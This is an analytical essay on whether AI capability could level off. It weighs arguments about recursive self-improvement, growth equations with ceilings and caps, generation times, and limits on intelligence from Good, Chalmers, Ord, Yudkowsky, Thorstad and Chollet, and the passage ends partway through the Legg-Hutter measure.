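# Could machine intelligence level off? Plateaus, bottlenecks and the limits of a single mind

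## What would it mean for machine intelligence to reach a plateau?

A plateau in machine intelligence is a level of ability at which AI systems stop improving, or very nearly stop, either for a time or for good. Since the 1960s, a number of statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that machines could far surpass human ability by helping to build their own successors, which AI systems already do in part. The idea of a plateau matters mostly as an alternative to this view. Whether machines would surpass us this way, and by how much, depends on whether something slows or stops the process first. People who expect a plateau disagree about what would cause it, and they often use the word for largely unrelated claims.

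### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In an earlier version of the idea, Good (1962) imagined engineers progressing from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby Newton, then teaching it how it was built and asking it to design something larger and cheaper.

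The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the reasoning out as premises, which makes it easier to see where a plateau could come in:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

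The loop in Good's argument depends on the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the gains compound, and after 49 rounds the newest machine has more than a hundred times the starting level of intelligence. The thesis only has to hold for enough rounds to produce a machine far above the starting level, so a limit on intelligence would refute Good only if it were low enough to prevent that.

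### The terms

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing part or all of the work of making better AI, which then does the next round. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of this process, Toby Ord (2026) applies the term even to cases where people still do almost everything or where the gains soon fade. "Intelligence explosion" is a narrower term for a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress keep accelerating. Some definitions also specify an endpoint. For Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), the explosion ends in systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. It seems cleaner to leave the endpoint out, because an explosion could begin and then stop at a modest level of capability.

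Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Takeoffs can differ both in speed and in the level of capability they finally reach. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) measures takeoff from when a machine matches a representative adult to when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, and a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days. During takeoff, the system may reach a crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement.

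*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Today's models already outperform people at many tasks, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks too. The bar for superintelligence is much higher. On virtually any task, a superintelligence would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on that one problem with the technology of 2010. It would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited time and tools could in principle match a superintelligence by first building one.

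Bostrom's looser standard is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. An AI could plateau between the two standards, a possibility that the word "superintelligence" obscures. An AI that stalled at the level of a good expert in every field would be far above AGI, but a large research organisation would still outperform it.

AGI, the lower end of the passage, is no longer far away. As of December 2026, AI models outdo people in many respects, though Genewein and colleagues do not think them general enough yet to count as AGI. Among recent results they list a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force (the forced Navier–Stokes problem) and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. They also mention that AI translated a 500,000-line program into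 another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They cautiously estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips give 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies to a little over eleven. AI has also begun, in a small way, to improve AI. It has found a more efficient method of multiplying matrices and helped to write the code of new AI systems, and Ord observes that the leading companies talk more and more about having AI design and build its own successor.

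### Four claims that share a word

Someone who predicts that machine intelligence will level off may mean any of the following.

- Ability has a maximum, beyond which no possible system could go. A chess program that always found the best move would have nowhere further to go at chess.
- One system can only become so capable. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second at most, so by Bostrom's calculation a brain whose parts must all exchange signals there and back within 10 milliseconds has to stay smaller than 0.11 cubic metres.
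- Extra ability stops paying. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a far cleverer forecaster would do hardly any better at naming the weather on a given day next year.
- The improvement loop slows down. In an example from Chalmers, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Human brains are limited in size, but people can still achieve more by working together in universities. Ability may have a maximum so high that nothing ever approaches it. A forecaster who can no longer improve at predicting the weather may still have much to gain from chemistry.

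The slowing loop is the one that people most easily mistake for a maximum, because from outside the two look exactly alike. If successive rounds bring gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time, the total settles about 21% above the starting level. Far more capable systems may still be possible, but this way of reaching them has stopped working. A slightly gentler decline gives a different result. If the gain in each round is 10% divided by the number of the round (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%), ability eventually passes every level, though it needs more than 600 rounds just to double. Whether diminishing returns lead to a plateau therefore depends on how fast they diminish.

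Test scores are a poor guide to whether machine intelligence has reached a plateau. No system can score above 100%, so a flat line at the top of a chart may reflect only the limit of the test. Ord makes a similar point about the "time horizon", a popular measure from the evaluation group METR. It tracks the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. If a system's time horizon went to infinity, it would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in that benchmark, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

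### Faster, more numerous, better

The claim about a single system needs some care because intelligence can increase in more than one way. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing organisation or system. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population, where 700,000 scientists of Newton's or Einstein's calibre would be alive at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

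The three forms have different limits. Speed is limited by the speed of light, which makes communication with distant colleagues very slow for a fast mind, and by physical processes that don't speed up when thinking does. Collectives do well when a problem splits into parts that different members can solve and check separately, and badly when it doesn't. An office full of hack writers, for example, would probably not produce *In Search of Lost Time*. We can't infer much about the limits of quality from either obstacle, because quality depends on what kinds of thinking a mind can do at all. So a limit on one form need not limit the others. If faster thinking stopped helping, more minds or better ones might still help, at least on some problems.

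Another, less direct reason comes from Bostrom's distinction between a system's direct reach, the problems it can solve as it is, and its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could solve after building something better. Any of the three forms could in time develop the technology for the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach. On this view, a ceiling on one form would delay progress without stopping it. The argument assumes that the first form gets good enough to build the others before it stalls, which is part of what a believer in plateaus would dispute.

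The forms are also not fully independent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, suggests that a single fast mind could do at least as well as a comparable collective, because it can try different approaches one after another. In its example, one person working at ten times the speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner. When the limit lies in the problem itself, as with the weather, it applies to all three forms.

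### A ceiling on the level and a cap on the rate

A ceiling is a level that ability can approach but never pass, whereas a cap on the growth rate limits how fast ability rises, but not how far. Ord describes two kinds of cap. Growth eventually becomes linear if the limit is on the amount ability can increase each year, and exponential if it is on the percentage increase. For example, an AI that could at most double its ability each year could still reach 1,024 times its starting level after ten years.

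Caps seem likely because each round of the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Redesigning the software wrapped around a model can take seconds, designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Cleverer designers can shorten these times, perhaps by a lot, but probably not to zero. A cap by itself isn't very reassuring, because if AI made research ten times faster and then never sped it up again, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

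The choice of scale also affects the two ideas differently. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength, so the same improvement in chess programs is a straight line in Elo and an exponential curve in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether growth is "accelerating" can therefore depend on the scale, but a ceiling appears on both of these scales, because when strength stops rising, its logarithm does too.

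### Where a ceiling could lie

Ord lists six places where a plateau could occur, possibly at very different levels. One is in intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game if the odds were against it, and would be unable to predict some chaotic systems and other agents. Another is in intelligence per unit of resources. Even with perfect algorithms and hardware, a mind would be limited by the resources available to it, and the Sun is only one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy. If a superintelligence that used the whole galaxy would be smarter than one confined to a single star, it would still take a long time to reach that level.

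The other four have more to do with how people happen to build AI. The hardware paradigm could impose a ceiling, since the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. The algorithmic paradigm could too, since the best possible neural network may use computing power much less efficiently than some other design would. Training data may lack what certain skills require, especially knowledge that is specific to a context or that nobody can put into words. Finally, progress may stall before it reaches any of these limits, because of some limitation in the AI that began it.

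Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AIs, because digital minds can run faster, hold more in memory, copy themselves exactly and pool what they learn. AI could still level off anywhere in a wide range above that. How long a plateau would last depends on its cause. Limits set by physics are permanent, whereas a ceiling due to silicon or neural networks holds only until someone finds a replacement, which could take a year or a century.

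Ord complains that discussions of recursive self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume that an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. An explosion that stopped at a lower ceiling could produce a considerably weaker system, and two explosions that began from different systems might end at different levels.

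## Must a machine that improves itself keep accelerating?

A machine that improves itself could speed up without end, grow at a steady rate or slow almost to a stop. The outcome depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, and on how long the next one takes. Most of the debate has been about how much each improvement helps, but how long each one takes matters at least as much.

### Do better designers make proportionally better machines?

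The case for an intelligence explosion depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines. In Chalmers's formal version, every machine in the series surpasses its designer by at least a fixed amount, so enough steps will cover any distance. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers answered that the definitions exclude such a series. They do, but the argument then needs a reason why the steps should stay that large. None of the 26 commentaries on the original paper focused on this point, although the whole argument may depend on it.

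The main support for the thesis is Chalmers's suggestion that Alan Turing was only a little better at designing things than an average person, yet this was enough for him to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. If small differences in designers' ability produce large differences in what they design, a 10% gain in ability might well lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation.

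The philosopher Thorstad (2024) criticizes the example in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad argues that the example comes from the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about a long series of improvements. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, and Turing's success is a reason to think that the gap in design ability was large. Both criticisms seem right, but the thesis could still hold over the limited range that Good's argument needs.

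Chalmers also makes the argument for any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. If better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming, that ability will explode whether or not "intelligence" names a single thing. But people care about programming ability mostly for what comes with it, and an explosion in programming might improve scientific ability while barely changing the ability to make peace.

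Many feedback loops look self-amplifying but never keep accelerating. After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument: a superteacher could teach even better teachers, so there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". One possible answer is that the capacity of pupils' brains limits what teaching can achieve, whereas a designer of machines can also enlarge the brain. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a commercial example. A manufacturer that spends $10 million a year on production pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes over 16 years to pay for itself. Profits fund research and research raises profits, but each round of research earns too little to fund the next.

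The essay also argues that no feedback loop in Earth's history has ever spiralled completely out of control, because the Earth still exists in its current form. This argument is weaker than it sounds. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the rate at which complex structures appear on Earth jumped enormously with the origin of life and again with human intelligence. Those processes may have limits, but they transformed the planet before reaching any.

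### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky recasts the proportionality thesis as a question about returns on investment. An AI can invest its thinking in faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms, all of which give it more thinking to invest, and the question is how much more it gets for what it puts in.

The illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. Its behavior depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. As the team withdrew a control rod in stages, the neutron level rose after each pull and then settled at a new steady value. After one more pull, the factor rose to just 1.0006, and instead of settling, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reaction down.

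The arithmetic carries over to self-improvement, at least as a first approximation. Suppose one unit of improvement makes another 0.5 units possible, those make another 0.25 possible, and so on. The total never exceeds 2 units. If the factor is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the limit is 10 units. At 0.99 it is 100, and at 1 or above there is no limit. When the factor is close to 1, a small uncertainty about it therefore creates a large uncertainty about the height of the plateau.

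Yudkowsky sketches three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an investment of *w* units of work returns only about log(*w*). Reinvesting the return hardly helps. If *w* is 1,000, the return is 6.908, and adding that to the original investment raises the return to 6.915, where it stays. In an "intelligence combustion", the factor is slightly above one, as in the world economy, and growth gradually speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. In an "intelligence explosion", the factor is well above one and the AI can reinvest quickly, without waiting for people to build chip factories.

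Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, largely on evidence from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so it does not seem to have faced steeply diminishing returns. If blind selection under roughly constant pressure could make steady progress, a mind that used its growing intelligence to improve itself ought to speed up. On this view, self-improving systems either get stuck without outside help or accelerate rapidly, and few spend long in between.

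The argument is suggestive but has a gap, which Yudkowsky partly acknowledges. Improving an AI by engineering almost certainly differs in difficulty from improving a brain by natural selection. Hominid evolution also went no further than people, so it offers little evidence about returns far beyond the human level.

### The case that intelligence lags behind its inputs

Thorstad challenges the growth assumptions more generally. The claim that intelligence will grow rapidly through several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. There are also ordinary reasons to expect a slowdown: good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold back the rest, and materials, energy and physical laws limit growth. An explosion is still possible, but the burden of proof is on the people who predict one.

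Thorstad's most distinctive argument is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the inputs that produce it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of five areas: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which few people would claim.

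Effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year, but it is an input, and ability could be growing much more slowly. The evidence is less uniform than Thorstad suggests, however. He invites opponents to produce a plausible performance measure that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon has since done so, and Ord describes its recent growth as exponential or perhaps faster, though it covers a narrow range of tasks. Yudkowsky had already warned against looking for a single law of returns, since chess programs, chip-making, evolution and scientific publishing have all followed different curves. Better software can also improve performance without more hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, the chess program Deep Rybka 3 ran on about a fifth of the computing power of IBM's Deep Blue and was rated some 500 points higher.

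### The growth equation

A simple equation helps to separate these possibilities. Let A be ability, however one measures it, and let dA/dt be the rate at which it rises. The standard model, as Ord sets it out, is

dA/dt = kAᵖ

where the constant k sets the pace and the exponent p describes how strongly present ability feeds into further progress. At p = 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, as the proportionality thesis would have it if every round took the same time. Below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate. Above 1, it more than doubles it.

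The table shows what follows when A starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of one unit a year.

| p | Kind of growth | Tenfold after | Thousandfold after | Millionfold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 9 years | 999 years | about a million years |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 4.3 years | 61 years | 1,998 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 1.5 | Infinite after 2 years | 1.37 years | 1.94 years | 1.998 years |
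| 2 | Infinite after 1 year | 0.9 years | 0.999 years | 0.999999 years |

When p is below 1, growth keeps slowing in percentage terms. At p = 0.5, a system that has become 100 times as able grows at a tenth of its original percentage rate. But diminishing returns of this kind produce no ceiling, because the system passes every level given enough time. Ord notes that the lack of a ceiling is a by-product of using a simple power, and that more flexible equations can easily produce a ceiling.

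At p = 1, growth is exponential, but it can still be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

If p is even slightly above 1, the curve becomes vertical at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, concludes that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad examines, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. People who use such models think that something will interrupt the growth, but that the curve may fit well over a large range of ability before that happens.

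In the power-law model, growth that outpaces every exponential always ends in a singularity, but only because of the model's form. If dA/dt instead equals A multiplied by its own logarithm, ability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. In Ord's example, this might happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another.

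### A plateau that nobody can see coming

To get a ceiling, one can subtract a term that starts out tiny. The logistic equation is the standard example:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. Suppose that K is a million, and that A starts at 1 and initially doubles every year. At first the damping term cancels only a millionth of the growth. After 10 years, A has reached 1,023 on the logistic curve, compared with 1,024 under pure exponential growth. No measurement of AI ability is precise enough to detect the difference. After 20 years, A is at about half its ceiling and growing at half its initial percentage rate. After 30 years, it is at 99.9% of the ceiling.

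The damping can come from having few improvements left to make, or from the difficulty of managing a system that has grown too large or complex. Ord points out that this difficulty could stop progress while the system is still far from optimal. If a similar term is subtracted from faster-than-exponential growth, ability again rises steeply at first and then flattens.

Thorstad uses world population to warn against extrapolating past growth. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known 1960 model it reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations instead projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A good fit to past growth is therefore poor evidence that the growth will last, and equally poor evidence of how soon it will end. In the logistic example, the first ten years look the same whether the ceiling is a million or a billion.

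### Does chess show that progress is slow?

The computer scientist Ed Felten offered a more specific reason for doubt in 2018, on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre. For more than 30 years, the Elo ratings of the best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line, although computing capacity and the efficiency of the algorithms both improved exponentially. Perhaps designing machines is like playing chess. If exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bring only linear gains in its skill as a designer, the growth rate depends on the logarithm of intelligence:

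dA/dt = k log A

A machine would then have to go from a thousand times some starting level to a million times that level to double its speed of progress. After a time T, intelligence has risen roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten, who has a background in the theory of how problems scale with computing resources, found this kind of diminishing return very plausible for machine design, though he did not claim to know. Intelligence still never plateaus under this assumption. It rises by slightly more each year, while its percentage growth falls towards zero.

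Whether the chess record shows diminishing returns depends on the scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A steady gain of 50 points a year, about the historical rate for programs, multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by roughly 1.33 every year. Ord therefore objects to treating linear Elo growth as a sign that chess AI is improving slowly.

Felten anticipated this objection. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) compares Elo with "ExpElo", a rating that grows exponentially whenever Elo grows linearly and makes the same predictions about who will win. It defends Elo as more natural, partly because the US Chess Federation divides players into skill classes 200 Elo points wide. A reader replied that players can only be ordered from worse to better, so any numbers assigned to them are arbitrary. Felten accepted that this was arguably true of chess but thought other tasks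 had a clear natural measure, such as the error rate of an image recognition system.

The argument depends on how much a better designer speeds up the design of the next machine, and the defence of Elo seems to miss this. The chess federation's classes show only which scale is convenient for ranking people. Felten's own formula illustrates the problem, because the growth rate it gives for the same machines on the same dates changes with the scale. If intelligence rises as T log T on one scale, then it rises only about as fast as log T on a logarithmic scale. On an exponential scale it rises as T to the power T, which outpaces every ordinary exponential.

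Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The conclusion is interesting only on measures that match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence.

Some facts stay the same when the scale changes. If a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the threshold for a singularity is therefore the same on both scales. The date when a system first builds its successor doesn't depend on the choice of units either, so it makes sense to look at how long each round takes.

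### The time between rounds

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI immediately sped up progress. But someone or something has to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker involves a similar delay. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl builds up in steps. In AI, each step lasts one generation time, which may be months or years.

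If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, ability stays finite after any number of years, because only finitely many rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. In the table above, growth with p = 2 became infinite after one year. Suppose instead that ability, A, rises by A² in each round and that every round takes a year. Ability then grows extraordinarily fast but stays finite, going from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years.

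Ord turns this into a theorem. Ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The gains, added up over all those rounds, have no limit.

Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the first round takes a year and the *n*th takes 1/*n* of a year, the times shrink towards zero but their sum is infinite. There can then be no singularity, because ability never becomes infinite at any date, however large the gain in each round. For example, if every round multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current value, ability goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then in the fourth round, after little more than two years, to a number 620 digits long, which is still finite.

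Now let the *n*th round take slightly less time, 1/*n* to the power 1.01, and add a gain of only 1/*n*. All the rounds together then take about 100 years, and since their total gain has no limit, ability becomes infinite by the end of that time. Growth is slow for most of the century, though, and after fifty years ability has risen by only about 69 units. Whether growth is heading for infinity is evidently a poor guide to how fast it will look to someone living through it. The example also shows that shrinking rounds can make a singularity possible even if the gain per round doesn't grow.

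Fermi's reactor illustrates a similar point about ordinary growth. Its reaction rate doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. Yudkowsky notes that with the same multiplication factor of 1.0006 but no need to wait for the late neutrons, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been some 1,200 times faster with the same return per generation.

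### Solomonoff's four years

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave the simplest model in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose computer speeds double every two years, and AI then takes over the research behind the doubling. After the first two-year doubling, the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would happen within four years.

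Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion. A machine could become much faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. But a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

The speeds don't have to double with each generation. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with showing that it would be enough for the *n*th generation to be *n*² times as fast as the first, but that *n* times as fast would not be enough. But the model leaves out almost everything that makes chips hard to improve. Chip-makers have needed more and more researchers and capital to sustain the doublings, new factories take time to build, and physics sets an ultimate limit.

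Suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings happen as before and end after 3.75 years. From then on, speed doubles every three months, a 16-fold increase each year. At four years, when the original model's speed became infinite, speed has risen 32-fold. Growth continues at this rate until speed reaches some ceiling.

The result depends heavily on the length of the shortest round. The next table compares several possibilities and lists the time each would take to reach a ceiling of about a million times the starting speed (20 doublings).

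| Shortest possible round | Steady growth per year | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (no acceleration) | 1.4-fold | 40 years |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 21 years |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 7.75 years |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | about 5.1 years |
| No minimum | None: growth keeps accelerating | just under 4 years |

Every row ends at the same height, because a minimum generation time caps only the rate of growth.

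Yudkowsky expects an AI to favour the quickest rounds of self-improvement. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour is far better than one that returns a hundredfold in a year, because the hourly gains compound to more than 6,000-fold over the same period. So an AI would rewrite its own code before it waited for a new chip factory. Ord doubts that the quickest rounds can carry the process very far alone. An AI can keep redesigning the software around a model, but if the model itself stays the same, the improvements will probably soon run out. Yudkowsky agrees that changes to an AI's code would hit a ceiling at some point, but hopes for much more from them before that happens. They disagree about how much improvement is possible without slow steps such as training and manufacturing, which a growth equation can't settle.

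### Four phases

Ord combines the cap and the ceiling into a single trajectory, which he considers plausible. For this trajectory, he assumes that each round improves ability by a constant factor.

The curve begins with exponential growth at a pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over more of the research, the work moves from human towards machine speed, and each new generation takes less time to develop. The growth rate therefore rises, making growth faster than exponential, although the rise slows as the time per generation approaches its minimum. Once research is fully automated, growth is exponential again but much steeper than before. Finally, ability nears its ceiling and the curve levels off.

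Accelerating growth does not always lead to a singularity. Suppose a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This is faster than exponential, and the power-law equation would predict a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would remain finite at every date. A period of slow growth doesn't rule out a later explosion either. Ord argues that returns measured over a limited range are real but weak evidence about what happens outside it, and recommends tracking generation times as well. He suggests governments could require the leading AI companies to report these times, particularly for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

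Some of the phases may also never occur. In the version of Solomonoff's model with a three-month minimum, the accelerating phase ends when speed has risen 16-fold. If the ceiling were only 16 times the starting level, growth would stop at that point, with no period of steady machine-speed growth. With a ceiling a million times the starting level, that period would last four years and account for most of the increase.

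## Is there a highest possible intelligence, and how far off is it?

Growth equations can include a ceiling on intelligence, but they can't be used to work out how high it is. Some researchers have tried to find it by defining intelligence so that it has a best possible value. Others have asked how much better than brains and current chips a thinking machine could be before it reached physical limits. The answers are hard to compare because a machine could be close to one limit and far from the other.

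### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

In March 2026, François Chollet, an AI researcher known for measuring the abilities of AI systems, wrote in a short post that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He thinks people are mistaken to picture it as a quantity like height, which could increase forever. He compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder". Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, more polishing makes little difference. The economist Noah Smith quotes the post on the blog Noahpinion.

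The idea builds on Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which sought a definition that would let researchers compare AI systems with one another and with people. Ord summarises the resulting definition of intelligence as capability per unit of input, where the inputs may include training data, computing power and any knowledge the designers built in. By this definition, a student who learns a game well in ten matches is more intelligent than a program that needs ten million, even if the program ends up playing better.

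A ratio like this plausibly has a maximum, since no learner can extract more information from data than the data contain. But a maximum ratio doesn't imply a maximum ability. Even if the best possible learner got only 1.5 times as much from each hour of experience as a clever person does, a machine that matched the person's ratio but had a thousand times the experience could become far more capable than the person.

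Chollet grants that individual people fall a little short of the bound, and that machines will have other advantages, such as greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. More contentiously, he claims that people can get most of these advantages too, by using external tools. If he is right, machines may have little room to surpass a well-equipped person. If he is wrong, they could become far more capable than people even if human intelligence is already close to the bound.

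### Coins, octopuses and general intelligence

Chollet had already argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He claimed that general intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is in being an octopus. He concluded that tuning a brain can't make it arbitrarily intelligent unless its body and environment develop along with it.

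Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The theorem is true, but it gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, where a thousand heads in a row wouldn't help you predict the next toss. Our world does have patterns, so some methods are clearly more general than others, and people can walk on the Moon while octopuses can't.

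Yudkowsky illustrates this with several ways to predict a coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is more general because it can learn any fixed bias. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. A person can also notice a repeating pattern, such as head, tail, tail. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that includes every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with short programs, is more general still.

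The example gives some support to both sides. If the coin has a 73% bias, someone who knows this from the start predicts only slightly better than someone using Laplace's rule, whose estimate gets very close within a couple of hundred tosses. As with Chollet's nearly round ball, there is little room for improvement. But if the sequence repeats head, tail, tail, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads. Someone relying on it will always guess tails and be right two-thirds of the time, while someone who sees the pattern will be right every time. The room for improvement therefore depends on whether the data contain structure that the current reasoner can't see, which is hard for that reasoner to judge.

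Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence that people miss a lot. The program taught itself the board game Go and surpassed all human players in three days, which shows that human skill at Go was well below what was possible. But it is weaker evidence about Chollet's ratio, because the program played millions of games to get there.

Yudkowsky also warns against reasoning that something is "bounded, therefore harmless", since a supernova's heat is finite but still far more than a fireproof suit could withstand.

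### Can tools make up for a small working memory?

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a personal essay responding to the 2026 statement, Towell accepts that people are close to the bound in Chollet's sense but denies that tools can make up the difference. People can consciously hold only about seven items in mind. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only a few at a time, and would miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. Towell's main example is protein folding, where a protein's shape depends on how a great many components affect one another at the same time. Biologists worked on the problem for decades, with supercomputers, before the AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes.

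Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is an external tool that people built. This seems fair, but it makes the claim about tools much less interesting. If the tools include AI systems whose reasoning no person can follow, people with tools may be close to the bound only because their machines are.

Towell also uses the no free lunch theorem to argue that human minds can be near-optimal only for the kinds of problems our ancestors faced. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because the theorem doesn't establish which problems our world contains. The point about working memory is stronger and doesn't depend on the theorem.

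Noah Smith takes a middle position in Noahpinion. He thinks people may already be close to the maximum at some things, and observes that Terence Tao sounds superhuman on mathematics but like any fairly smart person on where to have lunch. But he also suspects that much of the world follows "cloud laws", regularities that machines could use but that are too complex and diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. Language seems to be an example. Researchers spent decades looking for its principles with little success, and then language models learned to write like people. If economies or turbulent air obey similar laws, there is a lot of room above human ability that people can't easily see. This is mostly conjecture so far.

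### The Legg-Hutter measure

The best-developed theory of a maximum comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

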